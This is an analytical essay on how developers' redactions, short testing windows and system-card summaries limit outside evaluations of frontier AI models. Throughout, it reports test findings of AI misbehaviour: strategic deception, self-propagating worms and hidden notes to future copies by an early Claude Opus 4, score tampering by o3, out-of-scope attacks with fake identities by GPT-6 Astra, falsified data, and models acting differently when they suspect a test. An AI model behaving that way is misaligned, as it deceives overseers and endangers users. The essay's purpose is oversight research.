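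Some of the published evidence was sensitive. Anthropic allowed METR to include scores from unreleased models, which make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a reader who looks only at released models can make that argument.

### What Anthropic removed, and why

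According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

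This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy. Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and a public account of how Anthropic had sped up would have worked against that. But METR was studying what makes AI research faster, so almost any informative evidence might help a competitor speed up its own. A developer could cut the dangerous instructions from a report on a model's hacking ability and leave most of the results, whereas in this assessment a reason that sounds specific could justify removing nearly everything important.

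METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. As quoted by Brinsa, METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

To limit the damage, METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Together with notes elsewhere in the text, the table covers every redaction that METR considered important to its conclusions. The cuts did not affect all of those conclusions equally, as the accounts by Brinsa, Lorica and Mowshowitz make clear:

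| METR's conclusion | Evidence readers can examine | Evidence they cannot examine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Trends in benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Other evidence behind METR's overall judgment |
| AI probably accounts for most of the current increase | Remarks from staff and the results of informal polls | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations |
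| No obvious bottleneck would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year | METR's statement of the conclusion | The analysis of various bottlenecks |

The polls are a poor substitute for the missing evidence about AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and on average they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait weeks for a training run, and may find nothing useful. The interviews were also inconclusive. One researcher said AI had led people to try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

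The loss of the bottleneck analysis matters most for forecasting. A company can double its pace and then run short of computing power, data or good ideas. The doubling is less likely to continue if Anthropic is close to such a limit, and readers have METR's conclusion about this but not its reasoning. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is plausible here too, since a competitor would like to know what slows Anthropic down.

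### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This figure can be lower than METR's main estimate without contradicting it, because Anthropic was comparing its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR was comparing the company's recent pace with its earlier one, whatever the cause.

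METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", according to Brinsa, who reported both versions.

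The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had some reason to stay below two because it believed this estimate was probably too high. Anthropic also told the public that its confidence had fallen. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

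Even so, METR's wording was more informative. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.97. A reader will probably imagine a comfortable margin, but Anthropic's private estimate left almost none. Anthropic could have said "roughly two" without revealing a training method or an experimental result, so protecting secrets is a weak explanation for its choice of words.

METR had read the private version to review the risk report's section on automated research, and it published its review on the same day as the assessment. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. To judge how close Anthropic was to a threshold, a reader needed to know whether the company's estimate was well below two or almost exactly two.

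When the risk report came out, Mowshowitz welcomed the 186-page document in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the presumption that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The difference between the two versions is much milder than that, but it shows how a developer can leave readers with the wrong impression through an accurate sentence. Readers could not have noticed this until an outsider had seen both versions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review, so it apparently chose to leave the comparison in.

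### Whether Anthropic had editorial control

Anthropic seems to have had no editorial control under the narrow definition, which covers only conclusions and wording, since METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. But that depends on what counts as a conclusion. METR said it could freely share its "highest-level conclusions", and a long report also contains many smaller ones. For example, if METR had examined Anthropic's supply of computing power and judged that it would not hold the company back for a year, that judgment would be both a conclusion drawn from data and evidence for the broader claim about bottlenecks.

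Anthropic's cuts appear to have included findings, which an evaluator reaches by interpreting raw data. METR wrote on X, in a post that Mowshowitz quoted, that Anthropic had redacted some of the "key findings" that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. If Anthropic removed METR's findings about individual bottlenecks, it exercised some editorial control even under the narrow definition, although it left METR's overall conclusion unchanged.

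Anthropic clearly had editorial control under the wide definition, which counts power over what readers can infer. It allowed publication of the scores that help readers judge whether progress has sped up, but withheld the analysis that would help them judge how long the speedup might last. There is no sign that it selected evidence to flatter itself. The published scores support a conclusion that many people find alarming, and METR would presumably have objected to a misleading selection. But readers cannot compare the published evidence with what was withheld.

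Contract terms don't reliably predict how much a developer will cut. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing from it. METR's redaction notice for the November assessment mentions no veto, yet Anthropic removed most of the best evidence. The October reviewers called their work relatively lightweight, while METR's team in November had spent 11 weeks with far more sensitive data. Anthropic had much less to withhold in October, so its restraint then was weak evidence of how it would treat a deeper investigation.

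### What a reader can believe without the evidence

A careful evaluator's conclusion is evidence even when the evaluator cannot show its reasons. The more often the evaluator would reach the same conclusion if it were false, the less it should change a reader's mind.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 40% chance that Anthropic is improving its models at least one and a half times as fast as before. The reader also thinks METR would report a doubling in 80% of cases where this is true and 20% where it is false. After METR reports a doubling, the probability should rise to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. If the reader thinks METR would report a doubling in half of the false cases, the probability should rise only to about 52%. These numbers are invented, but they show that once the evidence is removed, how much the reader should update depends mostly on how far they trust METR.

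METR's conduct makes it unlikely that it stated something it did not believe, which helps with part of this concern. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's evidence while agreeing with its conclusion, which an evaluator eager to please would not have done. In November, it disclosed that the team was not unanimous.

An honest evaluator can still misread the evidence. METR was frank in May, but it has no comparable record of interpreting ambiguous data about AI research correctly. It acknowledged that its researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about how to interpret what they had seen. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is mildly reassuring because it suggests that they did not simply find what they were looking for.

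Anthropic's willingness to allow publication of the verdict also shouldn't reassure readers much, because a conclusion that Anthropic strongly disputed would have been a better test of that willingness. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and the verdict supported Amodei's public warnings. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was also planning to go public later that month. Some investors would welcome the news that a company was improving its product twice as fast as before, though others might worry about regulation.

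Readers should also avoid counting the same hidden evidence several times. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. She based this on her reading of METR's report and the policy's threshold, not on a second measurement of the acceleration. McCandlish's agreement comes from inside the company that supplied the data.

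Public evidence allows a more independent check, even when it is weak. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and it estimates researchers' output, not the pace of model improvement. Others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. But readers who doubt the assumption about code can change it and recalculate, which outsiders can't do with the evidence Anthropic removed.

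METR's right to describe the redactions partly makes up for the missing evidence. Readers know which evidence to ask for, and they know that METR did not rely on benchmarks alone, so a flaw in the index analysis would not necessarily refute the overall estimate. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and argued that legislators should want to see METR's full report.

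But a description of missing evidence usually identifies its subject without showing how strong it is. If METR says that Anthropic removed an analysis of bottlenecks, readers can't tell whether the analysis contained a decisive experiment or a few suggestive charts. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that the hidden case was stronger than the public one. The hidden case may be stronger, since most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing, but that evidence could still be ambiguous, and another expert might have read it differently.

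Readers therefore have reason to trust some of METR's conclusions more than others. They can examine the benchmark trends and reasonably believe that Anthropic has probably sped up, while doubting the exact figure. METR's range for the pace, 1.3 to 3, is about as wide as the 1.1 to 2.9 from the alternative index analyses, so the hidden evidence does not seem to have made the estimate much more precise. Accepting METR's conclusion about how much of the speedup is due to AI requires more trust in its judgment. A reader with no prior opinion on bottlenecks can reasonably move toward METR's view, but would be unwise to hold it as confidently as someone who had read the analysis.

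## Limits on testing time

A developer can limit what an outside report contains without cutting any of its text, because the developer decides when testing starts, which checkpoint the evaluator receives and when the model is released. These decisions determine how much the evaluator has time to find.

### The 2025 reports of shortened testing

When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test ...*. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working through a long task. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

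According to OpenAI's system card for the two models, METR's work "spanned 15 days" and covered earlier checkpoints. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest ...* reported that it lasted three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days.

Other testers apparently had less time. Days before the release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested models for it, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Some testers had under a week for o3. GPT-4's testers had up to six months and found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. With only a week, they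 could have written an honest report that missed those capabilities. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, though, because GPT-4's testers had few ready-made tests and some of their work would go faster today.

The newspaper also reported complaints about what OpenAI tested. The company had promised to check whether specially retrained versions of its models could help with misuse such as building biological weapons, but had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a different version.

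OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also said that there was no set standard for tests such as retraining, and that it followed best practices and documented them. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety policy.

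Automation can save time on existing tests, which a computer can run in hours. It helps less with a new model's unfamiliar abilities, because someone first has to work out how to test for them. The claim about checkpoints could well be true, but an outside evaluator can confirm it only by repeating some tests on the final version.

### How long evaluators have had

Published figures exist for only some tests. The last column of the table lists what the evaluator left undone or could not settle. Lack of time was not always the cause. For example, METR chose to leave several risks out of its Codex-Max assessment.

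| Model | Evaluator | Access before release | Left untested or unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI's testers | Up to six months, according to the Financial Times | Not reported |
| First o1 models (September 2024) | METR | About 10 days | An upper limit on the models' abilities |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | A week, with an earlier checkpoint | Any changes made after that checkpoint |
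| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days, according to OpenAI | More elaborate scaffolds, and a reliable check for deliberate underperformance |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | Outside evaluators | A week | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Whether low rates of deception reflected good behavior or awareness of the test |
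| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | No figure in METR's summary | Alignment, misuse, most kinds of sabotage, and a like-for-like comparison of scaffolds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | No figure in METR's summary | A robust measurement of ability, and most questions about alignment |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | Anthropic's compliance with its own safety thresholds |

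*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for the two Claude Sonnet models. It compares these periods with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. METR had half that for Claude Opus 5.5. The pilots that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 last between six weeks and four months, but they examine the company's internal work and are not timed to a single release.

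The missing testing-time figures for Codex-Max and Sol make those reports harder to interpret. Readers would give "we found no evidence of sabotage" less weight after four days of testing than after four weeks. Knowing the number of days wouldn't help a competitor, so a developer would have trouble justifying its removal.

### Why short tests tend to understate ability

A test score depends on the prompts, tools and scaffold as well as the model. If a tool returns a garbled error message, or a task's instructions are ambiguous, a model may fail a task it could have done. Evaluators find these faults by reading the failed runs, changing the setup and trying again, a process they call elicitation. Most faults they don't have time to fix lower the score, so a test that ends early usually gives too low a result.

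METR had too little time with the first o1 models to say with confidence how capable they might be. A small amount of work on the scaffold improved their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable when METR's access ended.

When METR evaluated Codex-Max, it read many failed runs by an earlier checkpoint and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warned that this procedure is biased upward, because METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. The choice of scaffold mattered more. With OpenAI's own Codex software, METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, though on a slightly different set of tasks. An evaluator with time to try only Codex might have reported less than half the time horizon METR found. Neither check changed METR's conclusions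 about risk, but METR could rule out a serious underestimate only because it had time for both.

Charnock and colleagues argued that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly have to rely on basic prompting and public benchmarks. These can uncover obvious weaknesses, but evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones in that time. A short deadline also reduces the value of other kinds of access. Evaluators who receive hundreds of pages about a developer's training methods, for example, may have only a few days to use them. Deeper access to the model can save some time. If evaluators can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, they need fewer runs to estimate how it behaves.

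Short tests can also make a model look too capable, for instance if evaluators have no time to check whether it succeeded by cheating. METR's figures for Sol varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating. But before a launch, underestimating a model's capabilities is usually more dangerous, because the developer may release the model based on the underestimate.

### How many runs can rule out rare behavior

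Evaluators need many runs to find behavior that occurs only occasionally. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

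| Runs without misbehavior | Rates they rule out | Chance of missing a behavior with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% | 74% |
| 100 | Above about 3% | 37% |
| 300 | Above about 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | Above about 0.3% | Less than 0.01% |

The 1% rate in the last column is realistic. METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts, according to OpenAI's system card. At that rate, an evaluator with only 100 independent runs would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no cheating at all. Even 1,000 clean runs would not rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 incidents a day if customers gave a model a million tasks daily.

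Real runs are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. In one task, METR asked o3 to make software run faster, and in 5 of 24 runs (21%) the model tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer. The overall rate was about 1%. An evaluator could run a thousand attempts at other tasks without learning that this one brought out cheating. The upper bound applies only to the mix of tasks in the test, and writing a wider variety of tasks takes time.

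The runs need not take long, since computers can do many at once, but reading the transcripts is slower. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each transcript, 1,000 transcripts take about 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Automated monitors reduce this work, but they make mistakes. METR's staff confirmed only about half of the cases of cheating that a monitor flagged for Codex-Max.

### The case against testing only the final version

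Giving evaluators more time with the finished model would solve only some of these problems. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint come too late to prevent harm during a company's internal use of the model. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures. An evaluator that can only send prompts to a finished model cannot learn whether the company monitors all its internal uses of the model, or how staff respond to an alarm.

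Apollo's remaining reason was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. This weakens the calculation above, because 1,000 clean runs put an upper limit only on how often a model misbehaves when it may suspect a test. If it behaves differently with real users, another 10,000 runs of the same kind would not reveal the difference. Apollo found Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates hard to interpret for this reason. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, concluded that Apollo, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation lacked the time and model access for rigorous testing.

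An evaluator that follows a model through training can compare versions and see when a behavior first appeared. It may also find the cause while the developer can still easily change the training. The UK AI Security Institute has described an event-based schedule, with new tests when a model beats the previous best during training, when the developer adds a tool such as web search, or when outside research makes existing models more capable. In September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, went further and recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

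Early test results may not apply to the released model, because the developer keeps changing it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that a model could change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator's version no longer resembled the released one. Evaluators can do most of the work on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one, but the developer has to leave enough time at the end. OpenAI left METR little time with Codex-Max, warning it of a possible bug in the supposedly final checkpoint only a week before the release.

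*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal by the LessWrong user annawang (2026), would fix when the testing period starts. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact version of a model, and then wait a set number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would initially be 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. The developer could continue training during the wait, since a ban on training would encourage it to submit fewer versions. The rule would prevent a developer from testing one version and quietly using another, but the wait would help outside evaluators only if they had access during it.

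### Release schedules and evaluators' capacity

Developers have reasons to keep tests short. They can lose customers if a release is delayed, and their staff have to supervise the evaluators' access and answer questions. OpenAI's competitors were releasing models quickly in 2025, and a company that waited a month alone might have lost customers to one that did no outside testing. This is a better argument for a common minimum period than for letting each developer choose its own, since a minimum would delay everyone equally.

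Evaluators' own capacity also limits testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the field of third-party assessment "relatively nascent" and noted that internal teams know their own systems deeply. Apollo Research concedes that developers have more context for investigating their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly gain. It argues that evaluators can compensate by specializing in scheming and spreading the work across several developers, but only if such assessments become normal. Charnock and colleagues assumed that an evaluator's staffing stays constant, so that more days bring more hours of expert work. If two developers plan launches within the same two weeks and the evaluator has only one suitable team, an extra week of access to both models may achieve much less than Charnock and colleagues assumed.

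A shortage of evaluators explains why a developer might not wait indefinitely for a team to become available, but not why it would give an available team only four days when it has had a usable checkpoint for two months. Without delaying the launch, the developer can also tell evaluators the planned date early, let them prepare on an older model, and keep the tested version available afterward with the same special access.

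### When a time limit controls the findings

Most time limits probably result from a launch date that the developer chose for other reasons. But developers often know what an evaluator has found before the testing ends. METR gave OpenAI early reports on both GPT-5 and Codex-Max, though there is no sign that OpenAI shortened the testing because of either report.

A developer could use a limit on testing time to suppress a finding. Suppose an evaluator has ten days and on the eighth sees signs that a model is hiding its reasoning. The evaluator asks for two more weeks, and the developer refuses. The evaluator can then report only "possible signs", and the developer can truthfully call the finding preliminary. The developer would be suppressing a finding if it had brought the launch forward because of the interim report. Readers usually couldn't distinguish this from a developer keeping to a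 date it had announced months earlier, because the report would be equally weak in either case.

Motive is therefore a poor test for outsiders, who can more usefully ask whether the time limit made the result predictable regardless of the truth. If a model misbehaves once in 500 runs, an evaluator with time for only 100 independent runs will see no misbehavior about 82% of the time. A developer that allows only 100 runs and then cites the clean result as evidence of safety has largely determined the finding in advance, even if it never asks to read the report. The same limit does much less harm if the evaluator tests only for common failures, or if the developer does not use the result to justify a release.

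Caveats like those METR gave about its o3 test help readers discount results from limited testing. An evaluator can also state how many runs it completed and what rate of misbehavior those runs could have missed. Developers could make such disclosure easier by agreeing in advance that evaluators may always publish the dates of their access, the version they tested and any request for more time that the developer refused.

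## Findings published only in the developer's system card

For many models, the outside evaluator publishes no report of its own, and its findings appear only as a few paragraphs in the developer's system card. The developer decides what those paragraphs contain and often writes them. Without its own report, the evaluator may have nowhere to disclose how long it had for testing or how many runs it completed. Readers can usually see that a passage is missing from a redacted report, but a summary looks complete even when its author has left something out.

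### OpenAI's answers about publication

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked developers which publication arrangements applied to outside evaluators. OpenAI, which reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", selected four arrangements and explained each:

- Evaluators may publish without approval if they test the released model on their own.
- Evaluators who want to publish specifics from the period before release need OpenAI's prior approval.
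- OpenAI prints excerpts from an evaluator's report that the two sides have agreed on or written together, but OpenAI has "the final say" over what goes into the card.
- In some cases OpenAI writes its own summary, which it shows to the evaluator before release.

OpenAI did not commit in advance to publishing an independently written report without redactions. Showing the evaluator a summary helps catch mistakes, but OpenAI did not say that the evaluator could insist on a correction.

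Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, selected the option of printing a full report and said that evaluators could publish without approval after release. It declined to name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm this. Elon Musk's xAI reported commissioning no outside testing of the model in question.

### Apollo's advice against releasing an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for the model, Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally". Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned afterwards. In some runs the snapshot tried to write worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another),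 fabricated legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo recommended against deployment even though it thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

The card quoted Apollo's summary, including the advice. Anthropic believed the main cause of the result, though not the only one, was that the snapshot obeyed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic had not yet fixed this when Apollo ran its tests. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also pointed to artificial details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", but called the increase in deception since Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly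 concerning.

This explanation is plausible. The obvious way to check it was to rerun Apollo's scenarios on the finished model, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had no such results. It relied instead on similar scenarios from its own automated testing tool, and concluded that the released model behaved roughly like others already on the market. Readers therefore have only Anthropic's word that the released model behaved better than the early version, whose bad behavior Apollo had reported.

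The quoted summary also does not give the deception rate, the number of scenarios or the number of runs. If the previous worst model had deceived in 8% of runs, "more than any other frontier model" would be true whether the snapshot had deceived in 9% or 60%. Anthropic's word "dramatic" suggests a large difference, but readers cannot estimate how large.

In a separate public post comparing how often different models scheme, Apollo Research quoted the sentence about worms and forged documents as an example of new behavior in more capable models. The results in that post were more mixed than the card's simple ranking suggests. More capable models schemed more on average, but results varied greatly by task, and on some tasks the more capable models schemed significantly less.

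The card's main advantage was speed. Two days after the launch, Fortune (2025) reported to a general audience that Apollo had explicitly advised against deploying an early version. A post on an evaluator's own website would probably have attracted fewer readers, and the advice was newsworthy partly because Anthropic itself had published it.

### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. Apollo received two early checkpoints, on January 24 and 26, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. In preliminary tests, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought its existing tests could reveal little about how the model behaved outside tests. Better experiments would have taken significant time,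 so Apollo gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat the work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

Apollo's request to readers is unusually useful. Without it, "Apollo did not find any instances of egregious misalignment" would have sounded like a pass.

Anthropic introduced the summary by writing that the engagement "did not yield conclusive results". Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a page listing its contributions to system cards, states: "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6." Both statements are accurate, but Anthropic's could describe an ambiguous test result, while Apollo's makes clear that the evaluator decided its tests were not informative enough to support a judgment. The card still reports that decision a few lines later, because Apollo helped write the summary.

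Because the card omits Apollo's figures, it also leaves unclear why Apollo's finding seems to differ from the UK AI Security Institute's. The institute, which Anthropic quotes on the preceding pages, spent three working days on an early snapshot and found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Apollo reported "high levels" of the same behavior. The two evaluators may have used very different scenarios or counted differently, but readers cannot tell without Apollo's rate and a description of its tests.

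In its own, much fuller summary, the institute reports that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at recognizing tests when asked. Shown a single interaction, it identified it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, against 15% for Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% for Opus 4.5. This makes the 2.3% figure less reassuring, since the model could often recognize a test but seldom mentioned it. The institute also found no sabotage of AI safety research, but warned that the model might sabotage such research extremely rarely or wait until it was confident of escaping detection. It did not give the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate what rate of sabotage the tests could have missed.

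### GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation

By September 2026, at least some outside findings in system cards included more numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra could do no real damage.

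In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive the projects' maintainers. In some runs, it first made honest contributions to win their trust. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. The card gives the counts, so readers can calculate that the true rate under the vaguer instructions was probably between 9% and 15%.

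The card also includes the institute's caveats. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about real systems. However, the institute noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking it.

OpenAI gave this finding little prominence. The card opens with a seven-point safety overview that includes the claim that Astra "is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" but does not mention the institute's result. In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model and reported that, in its own new test of whether a model exceeds its authorized scope, Astra did so in 0% of cases and Sol in 48%.

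These statements do not contradict the institute's finding, because the tests differ and the institute gave no rate for Sol, which might have attacked more often. OpenAI published both numbers but put its own in the launch post, which more people would see than the system card. A customer who remembers "0%" from that post will have a very different idea of Astra from one who reads the institute's section of the card.

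Apollo's part of the Astra card also mixes detail with omission. Apollo tested a near-final version for three days in six environments. In one of them, a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm false data would cause. The card gives no rates of misbehavior for the other five environments and does not state whether they produced anything interesting.

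Apollo again warned against treating low rates as reassuring. At its highest reasoning setting, the model showed signs of suspecting a test in 50.6% of samples. Given this awareness and the limited time, Apollo believed its results did not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI published this warning even though it weakened the favorable comparison with Sol.

### What government institutes found

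Government testers' findings are often harder to obtain than those of private evaluators. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic describes a week of biological testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center assessed whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory procedures and useful ideas to biology experts in a national-security setting. The description does not include the results.

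Anthropic's decision on biological risk was becoming difficult. Its automated tests were too easy, so they could not rule out the next level of danger, and it relied instead on trials with human participants and on expert judgment. It wrote that the margin for such decisions was narrowing. A government team's verdict would have been valuable here. The center may have asked Anthropic to keep the verdict secret, but the card gives no reason for omitting it.

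The card is clearer about nuclear risk. Anthropic states that it does not publish the results of tests by the US National Nuclear Security Administration and that, to protect sensitive information, the agency shares only high-level measurements with the company. Readers learn that results exist and why they cannot see them, but they learn no more about the model's abilities than they do from the biology passage.

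On hacking, the card reports that another week of testing by the center uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software, which the center planned to report to the software's maintainers. The center also tested the model on hundreds of hacking challenges, but the card does not give the number the model solved.

Developers also report government findings in their own posts. OpenAI disclosed in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the US center had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI agent, the center's testers could control the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so describing them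 did the company little harm and made it look responsive.

The same post is less direct about the UK institute's work on biological safeguards. OpenAI wrote that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger than before. Toward the end of the testing, finding an attack that worked against the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which OpenAI presented as a sign that it would catch a real attacker. The passage also implies that the testers could still find such attacks. An evaluator might have put that first, but OpenAI paraphrased the institute, so readers do not know how the institute would have balanced the two points.

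In April 2026, the institute's testers took six hours to find the attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. As with Claude Opus 4, an outside evaluator found a fault in an early version, and the public had to rely on the developer's statement that the final version was safe.

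The UK institute also publishes some results itself, outside developers' system cards. In a blog post covered by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it described its own results for a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview. The model completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

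A system card may lack a section on the institute because the institute did not test the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that this happened with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Readers who knew only that the institute had tested earlier Claude models might have suspected Anthropic of hiding the institute's findings.

### GPT-5: the card and Apollo's report compared

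OpenAI summarized Apollo Research's work on GPT-5 in the August 2025 system card, and Apollo later published its own report, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. The table compares the two directly. A "covert action" is one in which the model deceives someone or hides what it is doing.

| Claim | OpenAI's card | Apollo's report |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | 26 evaluations with more than 4,600 samples | An average over 24 environments, and 3,110 samples for the analysis of test awareness |
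| Covert actions by GPT-5 | About 4% | 2.46% |
| Covert actions by o3, the earlier model | 8% | 5.12% |
| Covert actions by GPT-5 trained to help with any request | 28% | 28.36% |
| False readings sent to an auditor, with a weakly and a strongly worded goal | 3.4% and 20.7% | 3.4% and 21% for GPT-5, about 0% and 1% for o3 |
| Awareness of being tested | Sometimes aware, and often reasons about what a grader wants | Reasons about grading in 48% of samples, recognizes a test of alignment in 14% |
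| Whether GPT-5 behaves better when it suspects a test | Some evidence that it does | No clear evidence, contrary to the card |
| Comparison with other companies' models | Apollo expects similar failures | Not discussed |

The rates in the report are lower mostly because Apollo adopted a stricter definition of deception in one environment, Impossible Coding Task, after the card appeared. GPT-5's rate there fell from 57% to 2.1%. In both documents, GPT-5 deceived about half as often as o3.

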